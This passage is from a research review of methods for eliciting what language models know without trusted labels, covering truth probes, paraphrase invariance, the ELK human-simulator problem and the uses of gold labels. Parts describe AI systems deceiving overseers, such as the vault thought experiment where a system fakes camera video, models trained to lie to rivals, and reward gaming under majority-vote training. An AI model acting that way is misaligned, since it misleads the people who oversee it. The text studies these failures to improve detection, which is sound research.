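| Truth | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Sentence length | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
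| Political leaning | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The last three columns are the eigenvalues. Sentence length ranks above truth on variance alone, but adding the invariance term reverses that order because length changes when a statement is reworded. Political leaning changes no more than truth does, so it still ranks first until the labels are added.

### A small gain at best

The EleutherAI team tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully in some contexts and to make systematic errors in others. They trained probes on easy questions in the truthful contexts and measured their AUROC on harder questions in the untruthful ones.

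| Method | Transfer AUROC, averaged over layers |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the average true and average false activations | 0.63 |
| Older principal-component method | 0.611 |

All three results are closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The 0.648 is also the best result from a sweep over many settings, so part of its 0.018 lead over the simple difference of means may be luck. The team reported that all the effects were small and that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". The variance term mattered more, although they had suspected it would be useless because it has no principled connection to truth. Negation consistency, the idea behind CCS, made the results worse on average across all layers.

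The test may have been somewhat unfair to VINC-S because the probes read activations at the answer word, where the models had received no fine-tuning. The team also averaged every probe's scores over the rewordings at test time, so methods trained without the invariance term still got some of the benefit of rewording. This may be one reason the term added so little. Still, EleutherAI describes the project's empirical work as largely unsuccessful. It also points to a separate 2023 study, led by Collin Burns, in which paraphrase invariance did not help strong models learn from weaker models' labels.

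### What survives rewording

The example with three directions shows why invariance is necessary but not sufficient. Rewording preserves truth because truth depends on what a sentence means, but it also preserves every other property that depends on meaning. For example, "Taxes on the rich should go up" and "Wealthy people ought to pay more tax" favor the same party. A labeling of the LIAR statements by party could therefore pass a perfect rewording test while being right about truth half the time. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can read political leaning with high accuracy even on data unlike their training set, so party is a realistic rival to truth.

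Informed human opinion also stays the same under rewording, as does the answer that a prompt asks the model to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied truth probes trained in contexts where the prescribed answer always matched the truth. Such probes can learn to track the prescribed answer and still pass validation on more data of the same kind. Labeled examples in which the two differed fixed this, raising the AUROC to 1.000 in the main experiment. Rewording the original examples could not have fixed it, because the prescribed answer would still have matched the truth in every reworded version.

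Requiring invariance can still rule out many bad candidates. Sentence length, punctuation and unusual words can all be salient, and a good set of rewordings varies them without changing whether the statement is true. On this view, rewording shortens the list of candidates, and a few gold labels are used to choose among the rest. A shorter list only slightly reduces the number of gold labels needed, but removing a very salient formatting feature could let a method find a good candidate it would otherwise miss.

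EleutherAI also expects invariance to work better in more capable models, but the evidence is mixed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, all well behind today's best, on reworded questions. They compared the result for the original wording with the most common result over all the wordings. In the Qwen 3 family, the two differed on 17.7% of GSM8K problems for the smallest model and 4.1% for the largest. On TruthfulQA, the figure fell from 21.9% to 13.7%.

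Activations did not show the same improvement. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on each altered set. Because the probes had seen the altered style in training, a fall in AUROC suggests that the model itself separated truth from falsehood less clearly. AUROC fell as the text became less like the models' training data, and fell fastest in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. Larger models were slightly more robust when asked directly whether a statement was true. The conversations about consciousness and chakras affected the 12B version of Gemma 3 less than the 27B version, and had little effect on the 4B version.

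Larger models may therefore give steadier answers without having steadier truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary, since it found that truth probes generalized well. A method like VINC-S reads activations, so steadier written answers support it only indirectly.

### Do changed answers reveal errors?

Average accuracy hides most of the instability. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, rewording usually changed accuracy by less than five points. For one small model on TruthfulQA, the original wording and a majority vote over all the wordings gave different results on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses canceled out, so accuracy was exactly the same.

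If a model's answer changes when a question is reworded, the change points to an error but doesn't show which answer is wrong. When *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options in a science test, a small model went from right to wrong on 149 questions and from wrong to right on 102. Even if a user knew that one of the two answers to each of these 251 questions was right, always trusting the answer to the original wording would have been correct only 59% of the time.

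Faghih and colleagues found that voting over the wordings did little to improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 went from 76.3% to 75.1% on TruthfulQA and from 94.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K. They also found that models often answer correctly under at least one wording, and took this as a sign of hidden knowledge. That inference is reasonable for open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but it fails for the true-or-false items used in label-free elicitation, because five independent random guesses include at least one right answer 97% of the time.

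The more serious limitation is that some errors persist under every wording. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38% correctly, and its result was the same under every wording for about 70% of the questions. Even after allowing for questions it declined to answer, at least a fifth of all the questions must have been marked wrong every time. The wrong answer may have varied on some of these, which a user could notice, but a user would see no such variation on true-or-false items because each has only one wrong answer.

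Two other studies give clear examples of stable failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), AI judges tried to find the step where reasoning went wrong. Rewording that step made no detectable difference to their accuracy, which stayed near 60%. In the other study, SlideChat was the most stable system under rewording, but it lost no accuracy when the experimenters removed the tissue slide or substituted the wrong one, so its answers apparently depended little on the tissue they were supposed to describe.

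The test is also reliable only if the rewordings preserve meaning. "This drug may cause headaches" and "This drug causes headaches" can differ in truth, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this kind of distortion in text rewritten by language models. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the rewordings, then used a judge and a second program to remove any that changed the meaning. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

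Even small failure rates add up. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning and each claim has eight of them, about a third of the claims will have at least one bad rewording. The problem is worst for accurate models, which seldom change their answers when the meaning stays the same. When Faghih and colleagues required a second judge to approve each rewording, the share of GSM8K problems on which GPT-4.1's original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%.

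Rewordings can also be too similar. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited two generated rewordings for each of 200 questions and found that they rarely changed the meaning. But for 69% of the questions the two rewordings were identical, so the second added no further test.

If the rewordings are decent, a user can still use changed verdicts to decide which items to check. Suppose a labeling of 1,000 claims is 80% accurate. Half of its 200 mistakes are unstable guesses that change under rewording, and the other half are settled misconceptions that do not. Rewording also changes the verdict on 10% of the 800 correct items. The user sees 180 unstable items, 100 of them wrong, and 820 stable items, also with 100 wrong. Keeping only the stable items raises accuracy from 80% to about 88%, but half of the original mistakes remain.

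Stable items need gold labels too, like items on which two methods agree. A random sample of thirty stable items has a 98% chance of including at least one of the settled misconceptions, which further rewording would not expose.

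## What if the trusted labels are unrepresentative?

No number of gold labels can separate two candidate labelings that agree on every question for which a user can get those labels. Suppose one labeling contains the true answers and another contains the answers a human would give. They match on every easy question and differ on 10% of the hard ones. Because people can produce gold labels only for the easy questions, both labelings still have a perfect score after 1,000 gold labels.

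Each gold label multiplies the odds between two candidates by the probability of that label if the first candidate is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Both candidates predict the same answer to an easy question, so this ratio is 1, and even a thousand easy labels leave the odds unchanged. Hard labels would settle the choice quickly. If the truthful candidate is always right, one label on which the two differ is enough, and 29 random hard labels have a 95% chance of including one.

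Trusted labels that cover only easy items also can't measure a labeling's overall accuracy. Suppose 40% of the items are hard and a labeling matches all 1,000 trusted labels on easy items. Its error rate on easy items is then below about 0.3%, but its accuracy on hard items could be anything. Its overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and more labels on easy items would not narrow that range.

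### The human simulator

The candidate that reports what a human would say comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the tampering would happen.

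To get at this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's own picture of the situation and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

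The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a stronger system finds a plan that people cannot understand. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Mistakes in the labels break the tie in favor of the human simulator instead of the desired direct translator. If people mislabel five of 1,000 training situations, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 995.

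Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that works in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy for which they could describe a plausible failure. They showed that easy labels do not rule out the human simulator, but not that training would produce one. They thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would stay honest on hard ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses trying to favor the direct translator without labels, by giving extra reward to reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can also earn this reward by using the internal state as a random number to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers then vary more without being more honest.

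### Equal scores, different behavior

The same problem affects machine learning outside elicitation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These predictors can behave very differently on other data, and arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, determine which one the developers get.

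Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal only this difference, so many pairs of values fit them equally well. For example:

| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
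|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 1 day | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.5% |

The last column follows from the standard formula 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β × D, assuming nearly everyone is susceptible at the start. More case counts from the first few weeks would not help, however accurate. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists therefore also use other kinds of evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

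In a second example, which uses real data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together in clusters, and each score used a different choice of variants to represent these clusters. All the scores did about equally well on British people who were not in the training data. Their performance varied far more on people in the "non-British" group, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. Choosing the score that did best on British data would therefore have been little better than choosing at random for the non-British group. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that, without further assumptions, tests on familiar data are not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data.

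Sometimes the wrong candidate scores higher on the trusted set than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink helped on that data, so a candidate that ignored it would have scored lower, even though a classifier meant to replace the doctor's judgment would have to work on images without ink.

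### When truth and another label coincide

An experiment from September 2026 shows how completely a trusted set can fail to identify what a probe measures. In the game used by *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A probe reads the model's activations just before it answers. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. The consequence follows from the labels alone:

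1. Training a probe on ally trials to find the true bit is the same calculation as training it to find the prescribed answer, so both give the same probe.
2. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit.
3. Swapping the two labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a.
4. The probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer therefore add up to 1 on rival trials.

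In a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the true bit perfectly, so the first probe's low AUROC for truth does not mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

More validation on ally trials would not have exposed the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained under different prompts were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials from one of those prompts. On rival trials from that prompt, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

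Probes can still succeed when the labels coincide. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The ally labels did not determine the outcome. It depended on the training, in ways that the paper's simple explanations, such as how often the model lied, could not predict.

The remedy is to train on trials where the two labels differ, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, and the paper includes no comparison with equal numbers. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than something the model had concluded. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in later layers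 of Gemma, but only 0.87 and 0.96 in two tests on Llama. A probe carried over from the stated-bit game to the inferred-bit game fell as low as 0.282. The remedy also requires labeled examples of the model lying, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has caught yet may have none.

### Trusted labels on easy questions only

The most encouraging evidence about easy labels comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They gave language models either easy or hard labeled questions, through prompts or training, and then tested them on hard ones. Their measure is

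(accuracy after easy labels − accuracy with no labels) / (accuracy after hard labels − accuracy with no labels)

Across four datasets and several definitions of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, easy labels usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gain from hard labels. For example, if a model scores 50% with no labels, 60% after hard labels and 58% after easy ones, the easy labels have recovered 80% of the gain. Recovery was lower when the labeled questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gain and third-grade examples 57%.

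Labels for easy questions can be a better choice than labels for hard ones, because hard questions are mislabeled more often. In one comparison on college science, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy than training on hard ones once 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones were mislabeled.

The study needed reliable answers to score the models, so its hard questions were ones that experts can answer. On those questions, an expert's answer matches the truth. A model that had learned to imitate an expert would have scored perfectly, so the results cannot distinguish such a model from one that reports the truth. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones.

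It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from the labels' content, since Shrivastava and colleagues closed much of a similar gap with random labels in a prompt. Hase and colleagues argue that the format of the examples cannot be the whole explanation, since very simple questions in the same format gave different results.

#### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed a test in which the truth and the model's output differ. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given Bob's name is trained to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 24 +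 31 = 65.

The main experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A user who trusts a model's behavior only in simple cases is in a similar position. For comparison, probes with full access to Alice's labels reached an average AUROC of 0.87 on her hard questions, and probes that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 at predicting the truth on his hard questions.

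| Probe | Trained on | Share of that gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal-component probe | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal-component probe | All questions, unlabeled | 36% |
| CCS | All questions, unlabeled | 15% |

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 without being trained on any hard questions or any of Bob's. The point of a label-free method is that it can use the hard questions directly, so it is surprising that doing so made both methods in the last two rows much worse. A user with a trusted set of easy questions may therefore get better results by running CCS only on easy questions than on all questions.

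As in the game with allies and rivals, the training data did not determine what a probe would learn. Mallen and colleagues point out that Alice's labels fit two descriptions, "the correct answer" and "what the model will output". When applied to Bob's questions, probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answers. The probes in the ally game also tracked the truth well at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones.

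Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose lead over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule needs only labels from Alice's questions. However, the preference for early layers comes from experiments in which researchers could see both sets of answers. With only Alice's labels, they would have had no reason to reject a late layer that scored slightly better.

These results make the human simulator look less threatening than it does in the thought experiment, at least for models of this size. But the quirky models learned Bob's errors in a short round of fine-tuning, after pretraining had already taught them to represent the right answers. A model that had learned a false belief throughout pretraining might have no separate representation of the truth for a probe to find. The averages also hide large differences between tasks, and the best probe recovered only 40%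 of the gap on school science questions.

### Trusted sets with something missing

A trusted set can also contain only one of the two answers. Suppose a security team has 500 command sequences it knows are safe and none it knows are malicious. A perfect detector and a rule that calls everything safe would both match all 500 labels. The team also cannot compute an AUROC, because that requires items of both kinds.

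Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when malicious examples are rare or missing in training. Their sets of command sequences were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and they measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. No method trained on the 99% or 100% safe sets had an AUROC above 0.75. Only a probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers did better, and it did not depend on the mix because it saw no command sequences in training. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

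That difference matters because the easy labels would have looked the same to users of either model. Success at comparing numbers does not show whether the skill carries over to malicious code. To find out, the team would need some malicious sequences with gold labels.

Imbalance does not always hurt, and its effects are hard to predict. On GSM8K, CCS and the principal-component probe did clearly worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but when every solution was incorrect, they did as well as on a balanced set or better. The second result is odd. If every solution is wrong, every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true, so subtracting each group's average activation should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Canavan and colleagues also found this surprising and did not explain it.

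Other trusted sets contain only questions that have correct answers. Gold labels on math problems can show that a method is good at math, but not what it does with a claim about how society should be run. On Canavan and colleagues' mixture of math solutions and political claims, the probe trained on easy labels was overconfident too, with less than 60% of the variance in its scores coming from the math. If the two groups of scores have the same average, a 60% share means the political scores are 82% as spread out as the math scores.

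Canavan and colleagues note that this mixture was somewhat artificial, since some methods just told the two datasets apart. The supervised methods they used as a benchmark were trained on political claims labeled as indeterminate, or with a target score of 0.5. A user could likewise add questions known to have no settled answer to a trusted set and check that a labeling is unsure about them.

### Wrong and disputed gold labels

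In the cases discussed so far, the available gold labels have been correct. But the annotators who guessed bloggers' genders for Wen and colleagues were right only 60% of the time. Their labels were perfectly consistent, so checking for contradictions would not have revealed the errors.

Suppose a user treated those labels as gold and compared three candidates:

| Candidate | True accuracy | Match with the annotators |
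|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 60% |
| Correct 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the annotators' | 80% | 56% |
| Imitates the annotators | 60% | 100% |

The worst candidate wins by 40 points on this measure. The labels would also barely separate the first two candidates, which are 20 points apart in accuracy but only four apart on this measure. Most questions that are too hard for people have no equivalent of the bloggers' stated gender that would reveal such mistakes.

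Moral judgments raise a different difficulty, because people can disagree without anyone having made a checkable mistake. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on two collections of moral judgments. On Norm Bank, which covers everyday situations, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with each of four models. On ETHICS, asking Llama 3.1 8B directly gave 65% accuracy on commonsense morality, and ICM raised this to 86%. On utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant, ICM raised the same model's accuracy only from 52% to 60%.

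A label is "accurate" here if it agrees with the annotators. Norm Bank is meant to describe what participants thought, not to set a standard of right and wrong. The annotators for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A mismatch can therefore mean that the model lacks a skill or that it has found a coherent moral view different from the annotators', and the labels cannot show which.

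ETHICS also discards ambiguous cases, for instance by requiring four of five annotators to agree. This makes the labels more reliable but removes disputed questions from the test, though not all of them. If the public is evenly divided on a question, at least four of five randomly chosen people will still agree 37.5% of the time, and the dataset will then record the answer they happened to favor as the right one.

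A third benchmark in the study shows that the wording of a statement can make it unclear what is being measured. The benchmark pairs 38 human rights with 213 social groups and counts a failure whenever a model does not affirm the right. ICM failed on 4.1% of these statements, against about 12% for the pretrained models asked directly. Some of the statements describe the present, such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model might reject this one because it is false in practice in some places, and the benchmark would count that as social bias. Every model failed less often when the statement said "should have", so some of the measured bias may be accurate description of current conditions.

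One option is to ask a question with a checkable answer, such as whether most adults in a given country would call an action wrong. Surveys can then supply gold labels. But this changes the task so that the human simulator, the candidate to avoid in the vault example, becomes the right one.

### Getting labels where they matter

Before collecting more labels, a user can compare the candidates' answers to see whether labels of the same kind could help. In the example of truth and human opinion, the two candidates agree on every easy question and differ on 10% of the hard ones. More labels on easy questions therefore couldn't distinguish them, and choosing the wrong candidate would affect at most 10% of the hard questions.

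This comparison covers only the candidates on the list, which may all share a mistake. *Predicting is not Understanding* describes a way to search for others. The method trains several models to do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. The more such models it can find, the less the familiar data determines how a model will behave on other data. The same method could search for labelings that match every trusted label but disagree on the unlabeled items.

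**Sampling from the target population.** The most direct remedy is to draw gold items at random from all the items that need labels, including the hard ones. This assumes that someone can supply a gold label for every item drawn. Suppose a user draws 100 items, experts can settle only 70 of them, and the labeling is right on 63 of the 70. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on the full sample could be anywhere from 63%, if it is wrong on all of the other 30, to 93%, if it is right on all of them. Reporting 90% assumes that the unsettled items are like the settled ones, when they are probably harder.

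In this position, extra expert time is better spent on the 30 unsettled items than on new ones. Settling 20 of them would narrow the range to ten points. Replacing the unsettled items with ones that experts find easy would hide the problem.

A random sample also stays representative only if the population stays the same. In the vault, a stronger system searches for plans that look good to people, so its plans will tend to be the kind people are worst at judging. A trusted set drawn from last year's plans would not represent these new ones.

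Mallen and colleagues tested a detector for this problem. They collected the probe scores from every layer for each of Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far each new question fell from that distribution. The distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, even though they had fitted the detector without any of Bob's questions. Such a detector can show that a trusted set is no longer a reliable guide, but it does not supply correct answers. The user still has to decide how large a distance should count as suspicious, and labels from easy questions may not be enough to set that threshold.

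Gold labels can separate truth from human opinion if they cover questions that people are known to get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks for three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, and comparing that answer with the operator's label reveals the error.

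They object that a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. The operator's labels would favor this reporter as much as the direct translator, but it would still fail when an AI system used a method that no human would have thought of. TruthfulQA has the same limitation. Experts know the answers to its questions, so its labels rule out a candidate that repeats popular misconceptions but not one that reports expert opinion.

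Researchers can also create such cases by training a model to give wrong answers on purpose, as in the experiments with Bob and with rivals. They already have the gold labels because they wrote the questions. This approach assumes that a falsehood the model was trained to give leaves the same traces in its activations as one it picked up by itself.

The answers to some hard questions become known later, such as when a forecast comes true or fails, a drug trial produces results, or someone exploits a flaw in a supposedly safe program. A user can store a labeling now and score it as these answers arrive. No published experiment seems to have tried this with label-free elicitation, and it rests on several assumptions.

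The model must not have seen the outcomes in training, so only events after its training data ends are a fair test. The record of the outcome must also be reliable. In the diamond thought experiment, for example, the system has learned to fake the video that shows the diamond on its pedestal. Finally, the questions that resolve early must resemble those that don't. If 60 of 200 predictions resolve within a year and 54 of them are right, the accuracy so far is 90%, but the accuracy across all 200 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Questions about slow or hidden harms are likely to be among the 140 still unresolved.

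Outcomes also arrive too late for any decision that depends on the answer. But nobody has to know the answer when the user asks the question, so outcomes are one of the few sources of gold labels that can go beyond what experts already believe.

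## Should trusted labels train, choose or check?

A gold label can help train a method, choose among candidate labelings or check the chosen one. A label used for training or choosing no longer gives a fair test of the resulting labeling, so a user with a few hundred labels has to decide how many to use for each job.

### Christiano and Burns on validation

Paul Christiano and Collin Burns discussed this in late 2022, soon after the CCS paper appeared. Burns had argued that label-free methods give better evidence about questions beyond human ability. A method that uses no labels works the same way whether or not people know the answer, so success on questions people can check is some evidence of success on the rest. Success is weaker evidence for a method trained on human labels, because it may have learned only what was in those labels.

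Christiano agreed that label-free methods are mostly helpful for validation, and added that including any available labels can only make a method more likely to work. But if a method needs the labels to perform well, its developers should probably assume that it is overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the labeled examples that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano was unsure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels, or to train on labels and validate with consistency. Burns doubted that consistency would work as validation, because finding that a probe trained on labels was also consistent would add little information.

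Labels can only help an ideal learner, which could ignore any it had no use for, but real training can't ignore labels this way. In the earlier example of linked items, a search that had to fit twenty correct labels settled on a labeling that was right on only 51% of the data.

The warning about overfitting is sound for large probes and small trusted sets. A linear probe with thousands of weights can normally fit 300 labels exactly, even if they are random. But a method can also need labels because the unlabeled data lack the information. CCS needs at least one label to tell a probe from one that gives the opposite answers, and ICM had no way to discover a preference for poems about the sun. Christiano similarly suggested that the labeled probes in the CCS paper may have scored higher partly because labels specify the task. New gold labels can reveal overfitting, provided they cover the kinds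 of items the probe will be used on.

Burns's doubt fits the theorem that every labeling has a perfectly consistent probe, so a consistency check can expose a probe's mistakes but cannot show that the probe is right. Suppose a user trains a probe on easy labeled statements and runs it on 1,000 hard contrast pairs. If it gives both halves the same verdict in 240 pairs, one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 240 of its 2,000 verdicts (12%) are mistakes.

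The value of passing a consistency test depends on how often bad probes also pass. If 95% of probes that generalize well would pass, and 40% of those that don't, a pass raises even odds that a probe generalizes well to about 2.4 to 1. The most worrying alternative to a truthful probe is one that reports human opinion. It would pass as often as the truthful probe, so a pass leaves the odds between the two unchanged, and Burns was right about this case. A consistency test is still worth running on hard items, where gold labels may not exist.

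Consistency is an even weaker check once training has rewarded it. In one majority-voting run in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose votes became nearly unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. Where gold labels exist, training on consistency and checking with the labels gives a much stronger check than training on the labels and checking with consistency.

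### When labels join the training

The most direct comparison of training and validation comes from weakly supervised learning, in which a model learns from labels that are easy to produce but error-prone, such as those from keyword rules. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five such methods on eight language datasets. Developers normally use a set of clean labels to pick each method's settings and decide when to stop training. All five methods beat the weak labels they had learned from when they had clean labels for this purpose, but otherwise they barely improved on the weak labels or did worse. Picking the settings with weak labels was no better than picking them at random.

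Zhu and colleagues then trained an ordinary model directly on the clean labels. With fewer than five labels per class, using them for validation worked better. From about ten per class, training on them worked better for most classification tasks, although finding names in text required between 50 and 400 labeled sentences before training was the better use. Even with five clean labels per class, the more elaborate methods barely beat simply training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones.

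This evidence favors training on the trusted labels, but it comes from favorable conditions. The clean labels came from the same kind of data as the test questions, and the researchers had between 500 and 23,000 further labels per dataset to measure the result. A user of label-free elicitation may have labels only for easy questions, and none left over for testing.

Canavan and colleagues tried to make the most of easy labels by adding two losses together:

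loss = CCS loss on hard, unlabeled items + w × error on easy, labeled items

Here w sets the weight of the labels. The CCS term was meant to find concepts that stand out in the hard data, while the easy labels, which covered comparisons of numbers, were meant to exclude concepts other than truth. The combined probe did not reliably isolate truth, and it still followed political party when the prompt asked whether political statements were correct. On the mostly safe sets of command sequences, adding the CCS term apparently hurt performance, since the larger model's probe did better with the easy labels alone.

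One possible reason is that a linear probe can satisfy the two terms separately. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks party and stays near zero on number comparisons, while another tracks which number is larger and stays near zero on politics. A probe that adds the two directions has a low loss on both datasets without finding anything the datasets share. The easy labels then don't determine which party the probe marks as "true".

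Canavan and colleagues used the easy labels to weight each probe in an ensemble in proportion to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). Suppose one of 256 probes has an AUROC of 0.9 and the others 0.5. The good probe gets 55 times the weight of any other, but only 18% of the total. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 would be just as useful if the rule reversed its scores, but the rule gives it almost no weight. On the mixture of math and political claims, an ensemble of principal components weighted this way ranked the math solutions worse than other methods did.

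Gold labels can also serve as a starting point. Wen and colleagues ran ICM on TruthfulQA with the 8B Llama model, starting from gold labels, random labels or entirely wrong labels. Gold and random starts gave about the same average accuracy, though results from random starts varied slightly more. Entirely wrong starts caused the moderate drop mentioned earlier, but they are rare in practice, since eight random labels are all wrong once in 256 runs.

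Starting the search from gold labels does not constrain it, because it can revise them, and doing so added almost no accuracy here. Eight gold labels would correctly choose the direction of a 70% accurate probe 87% of the time. TruthfulQA was an easy test, though, because truth was salient to the model and the consistency rule leaked information about the gold labels. The initial labels might matter more on data with two strong concepts, such as party and truth, or if the search had to keep the gold labels fixed, but Wen and colleagues did not test either case.

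### Mixing verified rewards with majority votes

The largest experiments on combining trusted labels with label-free signals come from reinforcement learning, where some problems have gold answers and the reward for the rest comes from the model's own votes or confidence. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model in several ways and averaged its accuracy across math benchmarks.

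| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabeled, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, with TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1% |

A thousand gold answers were worth more than 45,000 unlabeled problems, and simply adding unlabeled problems to them gained only 0.6 points. TraPO gained 3.2 by using the labeled problems to decide which unlabeled ones to trust:

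1. After each pass through the data, record the share of correct answers for every labeled problem.
2. For every unlabeled problem, record the share of answers that match the majority vote.
3. Compare each unlabeled problem's curve over time with the average curve for labeled problems.
4. Train on the unlabeled problems whose curves are most similar, and leave out the others.

Accuracy was over 40% higher on the tenth of unlabeled problems whose curves matched best than on the tenth whose curves matched worst. But votes that settle steadily on a wrong answer can produce the same curve as a problem the model is learning to solve, so the filter may let some shared mistakes through.

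The same experiments tested Christiano's claim that adding labels can only help. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 math problems and 1,000 problems from other subjects, with and without gold answers for the math. The gold answers raised math accuracy for three of four label-free methods but lowered accuracy on other subjects for three. With majority voting, accuracy on other subjects fell from 48.9% to 45.8%. Some of the other changes were under one point and could be noise.

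Where the trusted labels go also matters. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used gold answers for 20% of the training problems and majority votes for others.

| Model size | Votes only | 20% gold, placed at random | 20% gold, placed by their method | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
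| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

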